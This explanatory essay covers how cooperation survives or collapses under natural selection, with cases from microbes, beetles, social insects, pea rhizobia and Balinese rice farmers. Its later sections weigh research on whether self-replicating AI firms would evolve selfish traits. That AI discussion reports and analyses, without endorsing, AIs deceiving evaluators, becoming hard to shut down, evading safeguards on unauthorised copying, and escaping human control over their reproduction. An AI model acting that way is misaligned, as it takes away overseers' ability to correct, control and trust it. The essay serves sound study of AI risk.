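In that trial, the researchers had set the differences between groups themselves. They next let chance create the differences by diluting a mixture containing 10% producers so strongly that each of 288 wells received only a few cells. They let the wells grow, pooled them and diluted them again. With an average of two to three founding cells per well, producers rose to more than 95% of the population in five rounds.

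The timing of the pooling mattered because, in cultures left to grow until they stopped, groups with 20% and 80% producers reached similar sizes, so the more cooperative groups lost their advantage in output. The same problem arises in Taylor's full patches. Without pooling or refounding, the share of producers within each well would have kept falling. The experiment shows that small founding groups can be enough to favour cooperation, but the researchers imposed the life cycle that made this possible.

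### Breeding from whole groups of beetles

In experiments published in 1976 and 1977, Michael Wade selected entire populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*. He started each population with 16 adults and counted the adults 37 days later. In one treatment he founded new populations from the largest ones, and in another from the smallest. In a control treatment he did not select among populations, so only selection within populations could act.

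The selected populations diverged within three or four generations and sometimes differed in size from the controls by more than 200%. The control populations shrank from over 200 adults to about 50 in five generations, which Wade attributed to selection among individuals. Flour beetles eat the eggs and pupae of their own species, so feeding that benefits one beetle can easily reduce the next generation. Selection for large populations counteracted much of the decline seen in the controls.

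Wade's results showed that groups can differ enough in heritable ways for selection among them to work, which critics had doubted. They did not show that such selection is common in nature, because Wade chose which groups would reproduce and replaced the others on a fixed schedule. Selection among groups favours whatever makes a group more likely to found others, and the treatment that favoured small populations shows that this need not make groups more productive.

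### What selection among groups requires

In 1977, the biologist Egbert Leigh analysed when selection among groups can overcome selection within them. There must be many groups with little mixing between them, and groups must die out and be refounded often enough to offset the gains that selfish individuals make within them.

A simple calculation shows why mixing matters. Suppose that selfish individuals have an advantage g over restrained ones in the same group in each generation. Suppose also that entirely selfish groups die out more often than entirely restrained groups, by an amount D per generation, and that colonists from random surviving groups replace them. If a fraction r of the variation lies between groups, restraint spreads when rD > (1 − r)g. In a standard model of sexual populations with random migration, r is about 1/(1 + 4M), where M is the number of immigrants that each group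 receives per generation. The condition then becomes D > 4Mg. If g is 10%, the results are:

| Immigrants per group per generation | Variation between groups, r | Extra extinctions required among selfish groups, D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71% | more than 4% per generation |
| 1 | 20% | more than 40% per generation |
| 10 | 2% | impossible, since D cannot exceed 100% |

The calculation leaves out how extinction and refounding affect r. They can increase the differences between groups if each new group has only a few founders from one place. Cooperation survived complete mixing in the experiment by Chuang and colleagues because the cells mixed only between rounds of growth, and the small number of founders made the groups different again each time.

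Restraint also requires groups to compete often enough. Frank extends the tug-of-war model by letting s stand for how often groups compete relative to individuals. The stable level of selfishness becomes (1 − r)/(1 − r + rs), where r is relatedness. If r is 0.5 and the two kinds of competition are equally frequent, groups keep 50% of their possible output. If groups compete only a tenth as often as individuals, they keep about 9%. Competition between species is usually much rarer than that.

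Even groups that start as clones may not stay restrained if they last too long. A virus may multiply for many generations inside one host before it infects another, which gives faster-growing mutants time to take over. If this happens in every host, nearly all the viruses become highly competitive and no longer differ from host to host. Frank calls this short-sighted evolution, and selection among the parasitic Cape bees may work the same way.

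Restraint is more likely to persist when there are many groups, because some restrained groups must survive to replace those that collapse. With only three groups, selfish mutants may reach all of them before the first one dies out, or an accident may destroy the only restrained one. With hundreds, some are more likely to stay free of selfish mutants long enough to send out colonists.

A single well-mixed population meets none of these requirements. Every member experiences the same loss of output, so the term 1 − y cancels when types are compared. Only x/y differs between types, so selection favours greater selfishness however little the population still produces.

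## What else stops competition short of collapse?

Competition can stop short of collapse even among individuals that are not close relatives. Other individuals may remove the gains from selfishness, or selfish individuals may bear more of the damage themselves. The benefits of selfishness may also shrink as it increases or as the population declines. Each of these limits can fail, and many help only if they exist before the resource is in danger. People can also foresee a collapse and agree on rules to prevent it.

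### Workers that eat other workers' eggs

In a honeybee colony with a queen, fewer than one worker in a thousand lays eggs. Kinship alone can't explain this, because the queen mates with about ten males and relatedness among the workers is only about 0.3. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate how many workers would lay if nobody interfered. A worker that lays eggs gains sons but stops working, which reduces the colony's output. In a large colony, the two effects balance when a fraction (1 − r)/(1 + r) of the workers lay, where r is the relatedness among them. That fraction is 14% if the queen mated once (r = 0.75) and 54% in honeybees (r ≈ 0.3).

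When other bees police a worker by eating her eggs, she gains few or no sons, but the colony still loses her labour. Selection then favours workers that don't lay at all.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) tested this explanation by comparing nine species of wasp with the honeybee. They measured policing by how much less often worker-laid eggs survived than queen-laid eggs. Four of the species show the range:

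| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, no queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41% | 32% | 26% |
| Wasp *Vespula rufa* | 0.58 | 72% | 9% | 20% |
| Hornet *Vespa crabro* | 0.68 | 98% | 3% | 12% |
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98% | 0.07% | 36% |

Across the ten species, fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective. In colonies with a queen, more workers laid eggs in species whose workers were more closely related, the opposite of what kin selection alone would predict. In colonies that had lost their queen, where policing stops, fewer workers laid eggs when they were more closely related. Ten species are a small sample, and losing the queen changes more than policing because the colony will soon die. Still, the two comparisons together are good evidence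 that policing, more than kinship, keeps most honeybee workers from laying.

Kinship still helps explain why workers police each other. A honeybee worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25, but her relatedness to the average worker's son is only about 0.15, so she gains by replacing her sisters' eggs with her mother's. If the queen mated only once, the worker's relatedness to other workers' sons would be 0.375, and this reason for policing would disappear. In a comparison of 90 species that Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe, workers' sons made up 0.14% of adult males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% where they were more closely related to other workers' sons. Workers in some species with once-mated queens police anyway, perhaps because policing makes the colony more productive.

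Policing fails when individuals can evade it. Honeybee workers control what larvae eat and so which become queens, and only about 0.01% of larvae do. In *Melipona* bees, future queens and workers grow in identical sealed cells, so adults cannot control the larvae's development, and up to 20% become queens. Some bumblebee workers kill the queen that polices them, and parasitic Cape honeybees lay eggs that their hosts fail to destroy.

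### Plants and bacteria that penalise poor partners

Pea plants police another species, the soil bacteria called rhizobia. These bacteria live in nodules, which are swellings on the plant's roots, and turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. The plant feeds them carbon compounds in return. A strain that supplies little nitrogen saves energy while the other bacteria on the root keep the plant alive.

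Underwood and Poole (2026), in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, grew peas with a good nitrogen-fixing strain and a poorer one, and used nodule size to measure how much carbon the plant supplied. The poorer strain's nodules were smaller, even when they divided the roots between two pots and put one strain in each. Mixing the strains in both pots made no difference. The plant therefore compares nodules across its whole root system, so a poor strain can't avoid getting less carbon by living among others like itself.

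This kind of comparison fails when most of the partners are poor. As the poorer strain occupied more of the nodules, its nodules grew almost as large as the good strain's. Peas also cannot reject poor strains before the nodules form. *Competition, Nodule Occupancy, and Persistence of Inoculant Strains* reports that ineffective but competitive strains often gain the advantage over effective ones.

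The plant also applies the penalty to a whole nodule. In *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* (2026), Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues found that the plant punished a good strain as much as a bad one when they shared a nodule. In nodules with a single strain, the penalty reduced the number of cells that supply nitrogen, but these cells cannot leave the nodule to live in the soil. After 28 days, the cells that can leave were smaller but no less numerous. An earlier study found that their numbers had fallen sharply by day 56, so the plant may have to live that long for the penalty to greatly reduce a cheater's reproduction.

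Some bacteria attack possible cheaters directly. *The Limits of Our Explanation* (Khan, 2024) describes how *Myxococcus* cells exchange outer-membrane material if they carry matching versions of a surface protein. If two matching cells are not siblings, the exchange can deliver toxins, which stops outsiders from spreading with the group. Like the attacks between wild strains, this defence works against strangers but probably not against a cheater that has just arisen within the group.

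### Who pays for policing?

Policing is itself a public good. Suppose that stopping a cheater lowers one member's fitness by 1 unit and saves the group 5 units, shared equally among ten members. The member that acts loses 1 unit and gains only 0.5, while the other nine each gain 0.5 without acting. Punishing members that fail to police does not solve this second-order problem, because that punishment also lowers the punisher's fitness.

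Rankin and colleagues point out that the problem is much smaller when an individual loses little by policing, as when a worker eats an egg. A member that loses only 0.1 by stopping the cheater gains 0.4 overall. A pea plant avoids the problem because it keeps the carbon it withholds from a poor nodule.

Dionisio and Gordo, in *Controlling excludability in the evolution of cooperation*, describe a model by Steven Frank that shows how cheap policing must be. It extends the tug-of-war in which groups keep a fraction r of their possible output. A rare mutant puts a small effort δ into policing, at a cost of cδ of its fitness. Policing in its group averages rδ, which raises the group's output from r to r + rδ(1 − r), a proportional gain of δ(1 − r). The mutant spreads if this exceeds the cost, or:

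r < 1 − c

In a group of ten strangers, r is 0.1 and policing spreads if c is below 0.9. In a group of ten full siblings, r is 0.55 and c must be below 0.45, because siblings already compete less, so policing has less waste to prevent.

This result depends on competition between groups. The mutant does better than members of other groups, but members of its own group that do not police do better still. If the whole population were one group, every member would share the higher output, but only the police would bear the burden of policing. Selection would then remove policing even if that burden were small, unless the police received some benefit that the others did not.

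### Keeping part of the good for oneself

Exclusion reduces the harm that one individual can do to others. Dionisio and Gordo compare it to herders who divide part of their pasture into private plots, so that a herder who overgrazes a plot bears the cost alone. In their version of the tug-of-war, each individual bears a fraction g of the damage from its own competitiveness and shares the rest with the group:

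w = (x/y)[1 − gx − (1 − g)y]

Here x is the individual's competitiveness and y is the group's average. In a large well-mixed population, output settles at g/(1 + g) of the maximum, and competition for shares consumes the rest. If all the damage is shared, g is 0 and no output remains. If half of the damage is private, a third of the output remains, and if all of it is private, half remains. Unlike costly policing, exclusion can therefore limit competition even without rival groups, because the most selfish individuals suffer more than others.

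Cooperating yeast can evolve within a few weeks to keep more of a public resource for themselves. Raj and Saini (2024), in *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, grew six cultures of cooperators and cheaters on sucrose, which only the cooperators can digest. Cooperators fell from half the population to about 30% after one day, but after about 200 generations they had risen to about 70% in every culture.

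The evolved cooperators in all six cultures had extra copies of DNA regions with sugar transporter genes. Raj and Saini inferred from the genomes and a mathematical model that these copies probably let the cooperators take up more of the digested sugar before it drifted away to other cells. The cheaters had not become better competitors against the original cooperators. Cooperators that evolved without cheaters improved about as much, so better access to the sugar may have been useful even when there were no cheaters.

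A group that excludes outsiders can also miss out on the benefits of size. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* is less productive when several lineages mix. But its cells gather into a crawling slug before they form spores, and Dionisio and Gordo point out that larger slugs travel farther, which may be why the cells join with other lineages.

### When selfishness pays less

An animal that doubles its territory may not double its offspring, because it can't travel fast enough to use all the extra food. Kevin Foster argued in 2004 that diminishing returns of this kind can prevent a tragedy of the commons. Vampire bats share blood, and a well-fed bat gains less from keeping an extra meal than a hungry one gains from receiving it. Rankin and colleagues cite this as a case in which diminishing returns reduce the benefit of cheating.

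Diminishing returns alone do not stop competition short of collapse in a well-mixed population, because even a small advantage lets a more selfish type spread. In *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion*, Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues therefore assume that competing also harms the individual doing it. They write the individual's success as (x/y)ᵃ(1 − cx), where a measures how strongly extra competition benefits the individual and c measures how strongly it harms the individual.

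If c is 0, selection favours ever more selfishness for any positive value of a. If c is 1, selfishness settles at a/(1 + a). When a is 1, doubling one's effort doubles one's share, and selfishness settles at 50%. When a is 0.1, doubling one's effort increases one's share by only about 7%, and selfishness settles at about 9%.

A limit on selfishness that lets a species survive alone may be too weak when it has competitors. In one model, a species living alone with selfishness at 9% would be only about 9% less numerous than without it. But in one example, a competing species without internal conflict drives it extinct before its selfishness reaches 9%.

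Selfishness can also become less beneficial as a population shrinks. An animal has little reason to fight for a territory when empty ones are nearby. Rankin and colleagues describe a 2007 model by Daniel Rankin in which this feedback weakens conflict and can prevent a collapse. As a possible natural example, they point to bacteria that detect how crowded they are and, when density is low, make less of the toxins that kill their own species.

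Suppose that a is 2 in a full habitat, c is 1, and population density falls in proportion to selfishness. Without the feedback, a stays at 2, selfishness rises to two thirds, and only a third of the population remains. If the feedback makes a fall in proportion to density, selfishness and density both settle at one half.

The feedback can also work in the opposite direction. In the model of cautious prey, selection for hiding became stronger as the prey became scarcer. Falling numbers protect a population only if they reduce the gain from the behaviour that is harming it.

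### Genes that limit cheating

Sometimes a mutation that lets an individual cheat also damages that individual's reproduction. Suppose a cheating amoeba takes 20% more places among the spores, but only 60% of its spores develop properly. It leaves 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 times as many offspring as a cooperator, so cheating disappears without any policing.

In *Dictyostelium*, cells without the gene *csA* are less likely to end up in the stalk and so could cheat the others. But Dionisio and Gordo report that normal cells recognise one another through this gene and preferentially let each other become spores, so a cheater that loses the gene also tends to be excluded. Such links between cheating and harm to the cheater block only certain mutations. The *Myxococcus* cheaters that destroyed laboratory populations could still make spores when they were among cooperators, and a second mutation might repair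 the harm that a form of cheating does to the cheater.

Genes can also suppress selfish genes in the same body. Normally, each of an animal's two copies of a gene has a 50% chance of reaching any given offspring. If a selfish copy reaches 90% of the offspring but reduces their number by 20%, its success rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A gene copy on another chromosome still reaches only half of the offspring, so its success falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Any mutation on that chromosome that stops the selfish copy without much reducing the animal's reproduction will spread.

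Egbert Leigh compared this to a "parliament of the genes", in which the many genes harmed by a selfish gene suppress it. Rankin and colleagues list unfair inheritance among the conflicts suppressed this way. Suppression works because all the genes depend on the same body to reproduce. However, a gene close to the selfish one on the chromosome is usually inherited with it and can share its advantage.

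### Limits that must exist before a crisis

A fitness penalty for the individual that competes, or a link between cheating and infertility, can restrain a selfish mutant only if it is present when the mutant first appears. Density feedback can begin during a decline without any new mutation if individuals already respond to crowding or gain less from conflict when they are scarce. Policing often combines an existing trait with a response to current conditions. For example, a pea plant inherits the ability to compare nodules but withholds carbon only when it finds a poor one.

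New forms of policing, exclusion or gene suppression can also evolve during a crisis, but they may arise too late. The mutant Y chromosome described earlier rose from 1% of males to about 91% in ten generations. Even if its frequency doubled every generation, a suppressor that started in one animal in 10,000 would take about 13 generations to reach half the population.

People can agree to limit their use of a resource without waiting for a mutation. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom examined shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, some of which their users had maintained for centuries. Those that lasted generally had clear limits on who could use the resource, rules suited to local conditions, and a way for users to change those rules. Users or people answerable to them monitored use, penalties started small and rose for repeat offenders,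 and there were cheap ways to settle disputes. Some of these arrangements also reduce the second-order problem. For example, where farmers take turns using a canal, the next in line has a reason to make sure the current user stops on time.

### Rice farmers in Bali

*Averting Evolutionary Suicide from the Tragedy of the Commons* (Lansing, Chung and colleagues, 2021) examines how such arrangements withstand pressure in 20 Balinese subaks, which are associations of rice farmers who share water, maintain irrigation canals and agree on when to plant. Subaks have existed since the eleventh century.

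Pests give the farmers a reason to cooperate. Harvesting at the same time as neighbours deprives pests of their habitat, but planting together means that everyone needs water at once. In an invented example, an upstream and a downstream farmer would each harvest 100 units if they had no losses. If they plant at different times, pests destroy 30% of both harvests. If they plant together, a water shortage reduces the downstream harvest by 20%. Planting together therefore raises the upstream harvest from 70 to 100 and the downstream one from 70 to 80. Without pests, the downstream farmer would do better to plant later. Lansing (2017) modelled this kind of feedback between farmers' decisions and the ecology of their fields, and reported that the model reproduces the planting patterns visible in images of the terraces.

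For the 2021 study, the researchers surveyed about 25 farmers in each subak. They proposed that a subak's "steering capacity", its ability to make and carry out collective decisions, follows the relation:

SC = f(T, −D, −B)

Steering capacity rises with the threat that farmers perceive to their shared resources (T). It falls when some members dominate others (D) and when rules break down (B). The equation gives only the direction of each effect, not its size. Lansing and colleagues predicted that greater threats would lead farmers to suppress domination and rule-breaking.

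In the survey results, sixteen subaks formed a cooperative group and the other four formed two pairs. One of the four, Kulub Atas, had the highest threat score (90). It had frequent water shortages, and its main canal needed repair. But it scored only 4 for breakdown and 3 for domination, and its farmers rated its condition close to the average. Betuas had plenty of water and a threat score of 24, but it had the highest scores for breakdown (71) and domination (16). Lansing and colleagues classify Betuas as a collapsing tragedy.

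These cases fit the prediction, but the survey as a whole is weaker evidence. The subak with the lowest threat score, 9, had almost no breakdown or domination, so cooperation can last without much perceived danger. The survey recorded each subak only once, so it can't show whether rising threats caused farmers to cooperate more. Lansing and colleagues borrow the term evolutionary suicide, but these farmers change their behaviour by making decisions, which doesn't require natural selection.

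One cooperative subak, Pakudui, kept functioning during a severe dispute between two groups of villagers. The dispute had begun in the 1960s over income from temple land, and in the year before the survey one group blocked a burial for two days until the police intervened. Lansing and colleagues attribute the resilience of subaks largely to their meetings, where members must address each other in the same style of speech whatever their caste, so that they judge proposals without deferring to rank.

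The trouble in Betuas began outside the subak in 2002, when farmers learned that a highway would cross their land and speculators started buying it. Many farmers ended up renting fields they had owned. A subak's rules can limit how much water a member takes, but in Betuas they did not stop farmers from selling the land the subak depended on.

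## Would AI firms evolve by natural selection?

AI firms would evolve by natural selection if they differed from one another, passed their differences on to new firms, and those differences affected how many new firms each one founded. A self-replicating AI firm, a hypothetical business that is run by AI systems and can use its earnings to found copies of itself, could meet these conditions. Researchers disagree about whether such selection would produce harmful AI, and their answers depend mainly on who decides which copies run.

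### Lewontin's conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out the usual conditions for natural selection in 1970. Individuals must vary, some variants must survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring must resemble their parents. These conditions don't require genes. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich add in *The Selfish Machine?* that a population can be more or less Darwinian, depending on how fully it meets the conditions.

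AI firms could easily differ in success, since some would earn more than others and could afford more copies. Suppose firms of one type double in number every year while the rest grow by 50%. If the faster type starts as 1% of all firms, it makes up 15% after ten years and 76% after twenty.

Heredity is less straightforward. A new firm could inherit its parent's instructions, tools, records and model weights (the numbers that determine how an AI model responds). Computers can copy all of these exactly, but evolution needs some errors or changes to supply new variants. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a model that only copies its own weights replicates but cannot evolve. Selection tends to lower mutation rates in organisms too, but a language model could lower its own to zero. In the example, exact copying would let the faster-growing type take over, leaving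 no differences for selection to act on.

Firms with identical weights could still differ in their instructions, or develop different habits by serving different customers. These differences are heritable only if new firms receive them. If all the firms rented their model from one developer, an update could change every firm at once and erase any differences in how their models behaved.

It is also unclear what would count as reproduction. A firm reproduces if it founds a company that has its own budget, can go bankrupt independently, and can found further companies. Opening a second office under the same budget is only growth. Boudry and Friederich treat growth without distinct offspring, such as that of empires, as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution.

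Traits can also pass between existing firms. If one firm finds a pricing method that raises profits by 20% and its rivals copy it within a month, the method spreads to every firm, but the inventor founds few extra copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when developers share improvements across lineages. Their argument applies less to methods that a firm can keep secret, because only its own copies inherit them.

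### The argument that selection will favour selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI development will meet Lewontin's conditions and that competition among companies and militaries will make the selection intense. In this account, AIs do not have to reproduce as long as each version resembles earlier ones, for instance because developers reuse a successful design or its training data.

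Hendrycks then considers which traits would spread. If one AI must never break the law and another must only avoid getting caught, the second has more options and will sometimes do better. A company is also more likely to keep an AI that its daily operations depend on than one it can easily switch off. So AIs that are hard to remove can become more common even if no manager wants that. Competition also pushes companies to let AIs make more decisions, because checking each one takes time and money.

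Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whatever the AI intends. The term covers AIs that help one another but not people. The argument is therefore about harm to humans and leaves open how much AI firms would restrain themselves towards each other.

Selection can occur when Lewontin's conditions are met, but the conditions don't determine which traits it favours. Lawbreaking, for example, spreads only if it is profitable. If breaking a rule earns a firm 10 and the fine is 100, the firm gains on average when its chance of getting caught is 5% and loses when it is 20%.

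### Breeding and domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but reject the conclusion that it will produce selfish AI. They argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but then predicts results typical of blind selection, which nobody directs. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding.

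In biology, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. Boudry and Friederich consider current AI systems domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and discard. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. An army could select AIs for lethality, just as some breeders selected dogs for fighting.

Competition might force companies to choose dangerous systems even if none of them wanted to. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition between airlines made flying safer, because passengers wanted safety and regulators and courts punished failures. Security failures revealed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its developers don't fully understand how it works. But breeders shaped plants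 and animals for centuries without understanding genes.

The airline example works partly because the passengers who choose an airline are also the people at risk. An AI firm's customers may not know or care about the harm it does to others, including any damage to a shared resource. Selection could then fail to act against that harm even if every customer chose carefully. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) makes the related point that which behaviour persists under selection depends on what the environment rewards.

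### Models that include human choices

In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen responded to Hendrycks in a Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, by asking for a formal model. He wanted the model to reflect that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least at first, and that they can use contracts to give AIs a reason to serve them well.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own descendants while people decide how much computing power each one receives. An AI's fitness is the amount it receives. Average fitness can fall over time because an AI may design descendants less successful than itself. Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a fixed copy of itself, fitness approaches the highest level the AIs can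 reach.

AIs with high fitness may not serve people well. Suppose an AI's score is the value of its work plus whatever it gains by deceiving its evaluators. An honest AI whose work is worth 8 then receives less computing power than one whose work is worth 7 and whose deception adds 3. An AI that combines the better work with the deception scores 11 and beats both. Harris therefore expects selection for both ability and deception, and suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. The model leaves out communication between AIs and how AIs might respond to what people do.

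*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) comes closer to Cowen's first request. In their model, AI behaviour affects the growth of the human population, and people's responses affect how much the AIs reproduce. Selection can favour AIs that help people even if helping makes them reproduce less in the short term. This requires people to support the AIs that help them, and the AIs to keep depending on that support.

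A simple calculation illustrates both requirements. Unhelpful firms found 10 copies a year, and helpful ones found 9 because helping costs money. People then pay for 3 more copies of any firm they believe is helpful:

| Share of firms that people judge correctly | Copies per helpful firm | Copies per unhelpful firm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| 60% | 10.8 | 11.2 |

Helpful firms spread in the first case and decline in the second. If people can pay for only one extra copy, helpful firms gain no advantage even when people judge every firm correctly. Lo and Zhao find that the advantage can also disappear as a growing number of AIs share limited human support. Even if the advantage lasts, selection may favour firms that give humans too little help to survive.

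### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about "evolvable AI" in the journal PNAS. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, distinguishes a "breeder" setting, where people choose the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" setting, where selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They report that even very simple digital replicators reliably evolve cheating and parasitism in ecosystem settings.

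The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* also casts doubt on whether breeding AIs will remain safe. Breeding sheep for wool does not make them harder to control, but selecting AIs for intelligence may make them better at deceiving people and escaping. Imperfect control also favours AIs that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. If a safeguard stops 99% of ordinary unauthorised copies but only half of those made by a rare variant, the variant's copies are 50 times as likely to survive.

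Boudry answered in a July 2026 comment in PNAS, and *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* gives a longer version. One dispute concerns AI that anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues think that selection by so many users resembles ecology more than breeding. Boudry replies that thousands of independent breeders also shaped dogs and medieval crops. Even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents modify their own code, people chose the tests that largely determine which agents produce offspring.

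Boudry adds that chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. This is only limited reassurance about AI firms, because a chess program only chooses chess moves, whereas a firm could spend money, sign contracts and rent computers.

Boudry expects that someone will eventually release self-replicating AIs, by accident or on purpose, but thinks that defenders could contain them as they contain computer viruses. He also argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. But the chytrid fungus has probably done so repeatedly, and we may be missing other cases because we mostly observe species that survived.

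Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that the possible harm is too great to wait for certainty. They also point out that breeders of complex AIs can test only behaviour, and these tests may miss rare failures. For instance, 1,000 independent tests have about a 90% chance of missing a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses. Current AI systems have copied themselves in tests. Müller and colleagues regard this as a possible route to an ecosystem setting, though they do not attribute it to evolution.

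In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. Boudry also argues that today's language models do not deceive people in the biological sense, because a model's spread does not depend on whether its deception succeeds. This argument would not apply to a self-replicating AI firm that profited from misleading its customers, because the firm could spend the extra profit on copies of itself.

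Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings but argue that regulators need a way to tell when a system is moving from one to the other. They propose assessing five properties, which in an AI firm might look like this:

| Property to assess | Possible example in an AI firm |
|---|---|
| Copying without supervision | The firm starts a new firm without anyone's approval |
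| Inheritance | The new firm receives its parent's instructions, memories and tools |
| Variation | Firms rewrite their instructions or retrain their models |
| Selection | More profitable firms found more copies |
| Access to the outside world | The firm can use bank accounts and rent computers |

Developers would have to keep records of how each version descended from earlier ones. Before release, they would have to show that a system could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and that it passed shutdown tests. Most of these requirements are yes-or-no, but regulators would need to decide how much inheritance or variation is too much in a system that people partly supervise.

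### Firms that redesign themselves

Organisms depend on mutations that arise regardless of whether they will be useful, but an AI firm could study its own failures and design a better successor. Boudry and Friederich think that such foresight makes evolution less Darwinian, and that highly intelligent AIs would direct their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. Müller and colleagues consider this ability dangerous, because AIs that improve by design and pass on what they learn could evolve much faster than organisms.

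*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), by the same team as the coevolution model, compares the speed of three kinds of evolution. In Darwinian evolution, each lineage keeps its inherited behaviour and the better-adapted lineages grow faster. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In agent-directed evolution, individuals generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest and Darwinian evolution the slowest.

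The model can apply to firms that choose between two products, A and B. Only one product succeeds each year, and every firm offering the other closes. If A succeeds in 80% of years, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 80% of its firms offer A, because the firms offering B survive the years when A fails. If nearly all lineages start with an even split, a lineage with the best split that starts as one firm in a million would typically need about 72 years to reach half of all firms through selection alone. If every lineage instead learned enough to halve its gap from the best split each year, all of them would be within one percentage point of it after five years.

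The direction depends on how the firms evaluate their designs. If they wrongly aim to have 30% of firms offer A, they approach that target just as quickly, but their lineages grow more slowly than before they started learning. Lo and Zhao show that testing more variants only moves the firms toward the wrong target faster. Selection on actual results can eventually correct the error, but this may take a long time.

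Deliberate redesign can also oppose selection. Suppose aggressive firms produce 10% more copies of themselves than restrained ones do, but people redesign some of the new aggressive firms to be restrained. Aggression disappears if people redesign 10% of these firms in each generation, but if they redesign only 2%, aggressive firms settle at 78% of the population.

Redesigning AI firms to be restrained would hold back a profitable but harmful trait only if every firm were redesigned, or if those that refused were prevented from founding copies. If each firm decides whether to make its copies restrained, those that refuse leave more aggressive descendants, and selection favours refusal. Foresight within firms can therefore speed up adaptation without weakening selection between them.

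### What all sides accept

Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich, and Müller and colleagues all accept that natural selection can act on AI, and that AIs reproducing without human supervision and competing for resources would be dangerous. Boudry supports the proposal by Müller and colleagues to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. The main disagreement is over how close AI development is to that situation, and whether market competition could produce selfish AI while people still control how AIs reproduce.

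A self-replicating AI firm could be domesticated or feral, depending on whether people controlled its reproduction. It would be domesticated if a person had to approve every copy and could refuse, although that person might approve harmful firms because they were profitable. It would be feral if it could rent computers and set up copies of itself without approval, even though customers would still influence which firms prospered.

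## What does the biological record imply for AI firms sharing Earth?

If AI firms reproduced and competed like organisms, selection alone would not stop them from damaging the planet they share. If they damaged something they needed, their own losses might slow them down. But that feedback would not protect things that only people and other living things need, such as breathable air, tolerable temperatures and farmland. Those would survive only if the firms still depended on people or valued their welfare, or if people could enforce limits on the firms. Self-replicating AI firms are hypothetical, so these conclusions are inferences from biology, although arguments about automated economies and experiments with AI agents are relevant to some of them.

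### Two kinds of harm

Suppose 100 firms cool their computers with water from one lake. A firm that expands earns an extra 10 but does 20 of damage to the water supply, which all 100 firms bear equally. Its own share of that damage is only 0.2, so it gains 9.8. If every firm expands, each earns 10 and loses 20. This is the same problem as Hardin's pasture. If selection keeps favouring expansion until the water runs out and the firms fail, the result is evolutionary suicide.

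Suppose instead that the damage of 20 falls on farmland that the firms do not use. Each firm gains 10 by expanding, and if they all expand, each is better off by 10. The firms face no tragedy of the commons among themselves, and they can keep multiplying while the farmland disappears. The closer parallel is a parasite with a second host, like the chytrid fungus that persists on common frogs while it destroys a rare species.

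The two harms need different remedies. A single owner of all 100 firms would stop them from expanding at the lake, because each expansion would earn 10 and cost the owner 20. The owner would keep destroying the farmland, because each expansion there would earn 10 and cost the owner nothing. Kinship, policing and agreements among firms can therefore prevent the first harm without reducing the second.

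Some resources fall between the two. Hot weather makes computers more expensive to cool, so a warmer climate would cost AI firms money. But heat that kills crops and farm workers might only raise a firm's electricity bill. Firms that protected the climate only for their own benefit could still let it get too hot for people to survive.

The table applies the conditions from the biological cases to both harms. Its entries are inferences from those cases, not findings about firms.

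| Condition | If firms need the resource | If only people and other life need it | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Some restraint, because firms' growth slows as the resource declines | Ruin, unless firms need the people it supports | Whether firms can live by trading with each other |
| Thresholds and delays | Ruin, if losses come too late or too suddenly | Ruin, if people notice too late | How fast firms multiply and how soon damage shows |
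| Mixing and number of groups | Ruin of global resources, possible restraint with local ones | Ruin | Whether regions can keep outside firms out |
| Relatedness | Restraint within a lineage, competition between lineages | No effect | Whether copies share an aim, and how many lineages there are |
| Policing, ownership and negotiation | Restraint, if someone gains by enforcing it | Restraint, if people have power over the firms | Who controls electricity, chips and money |
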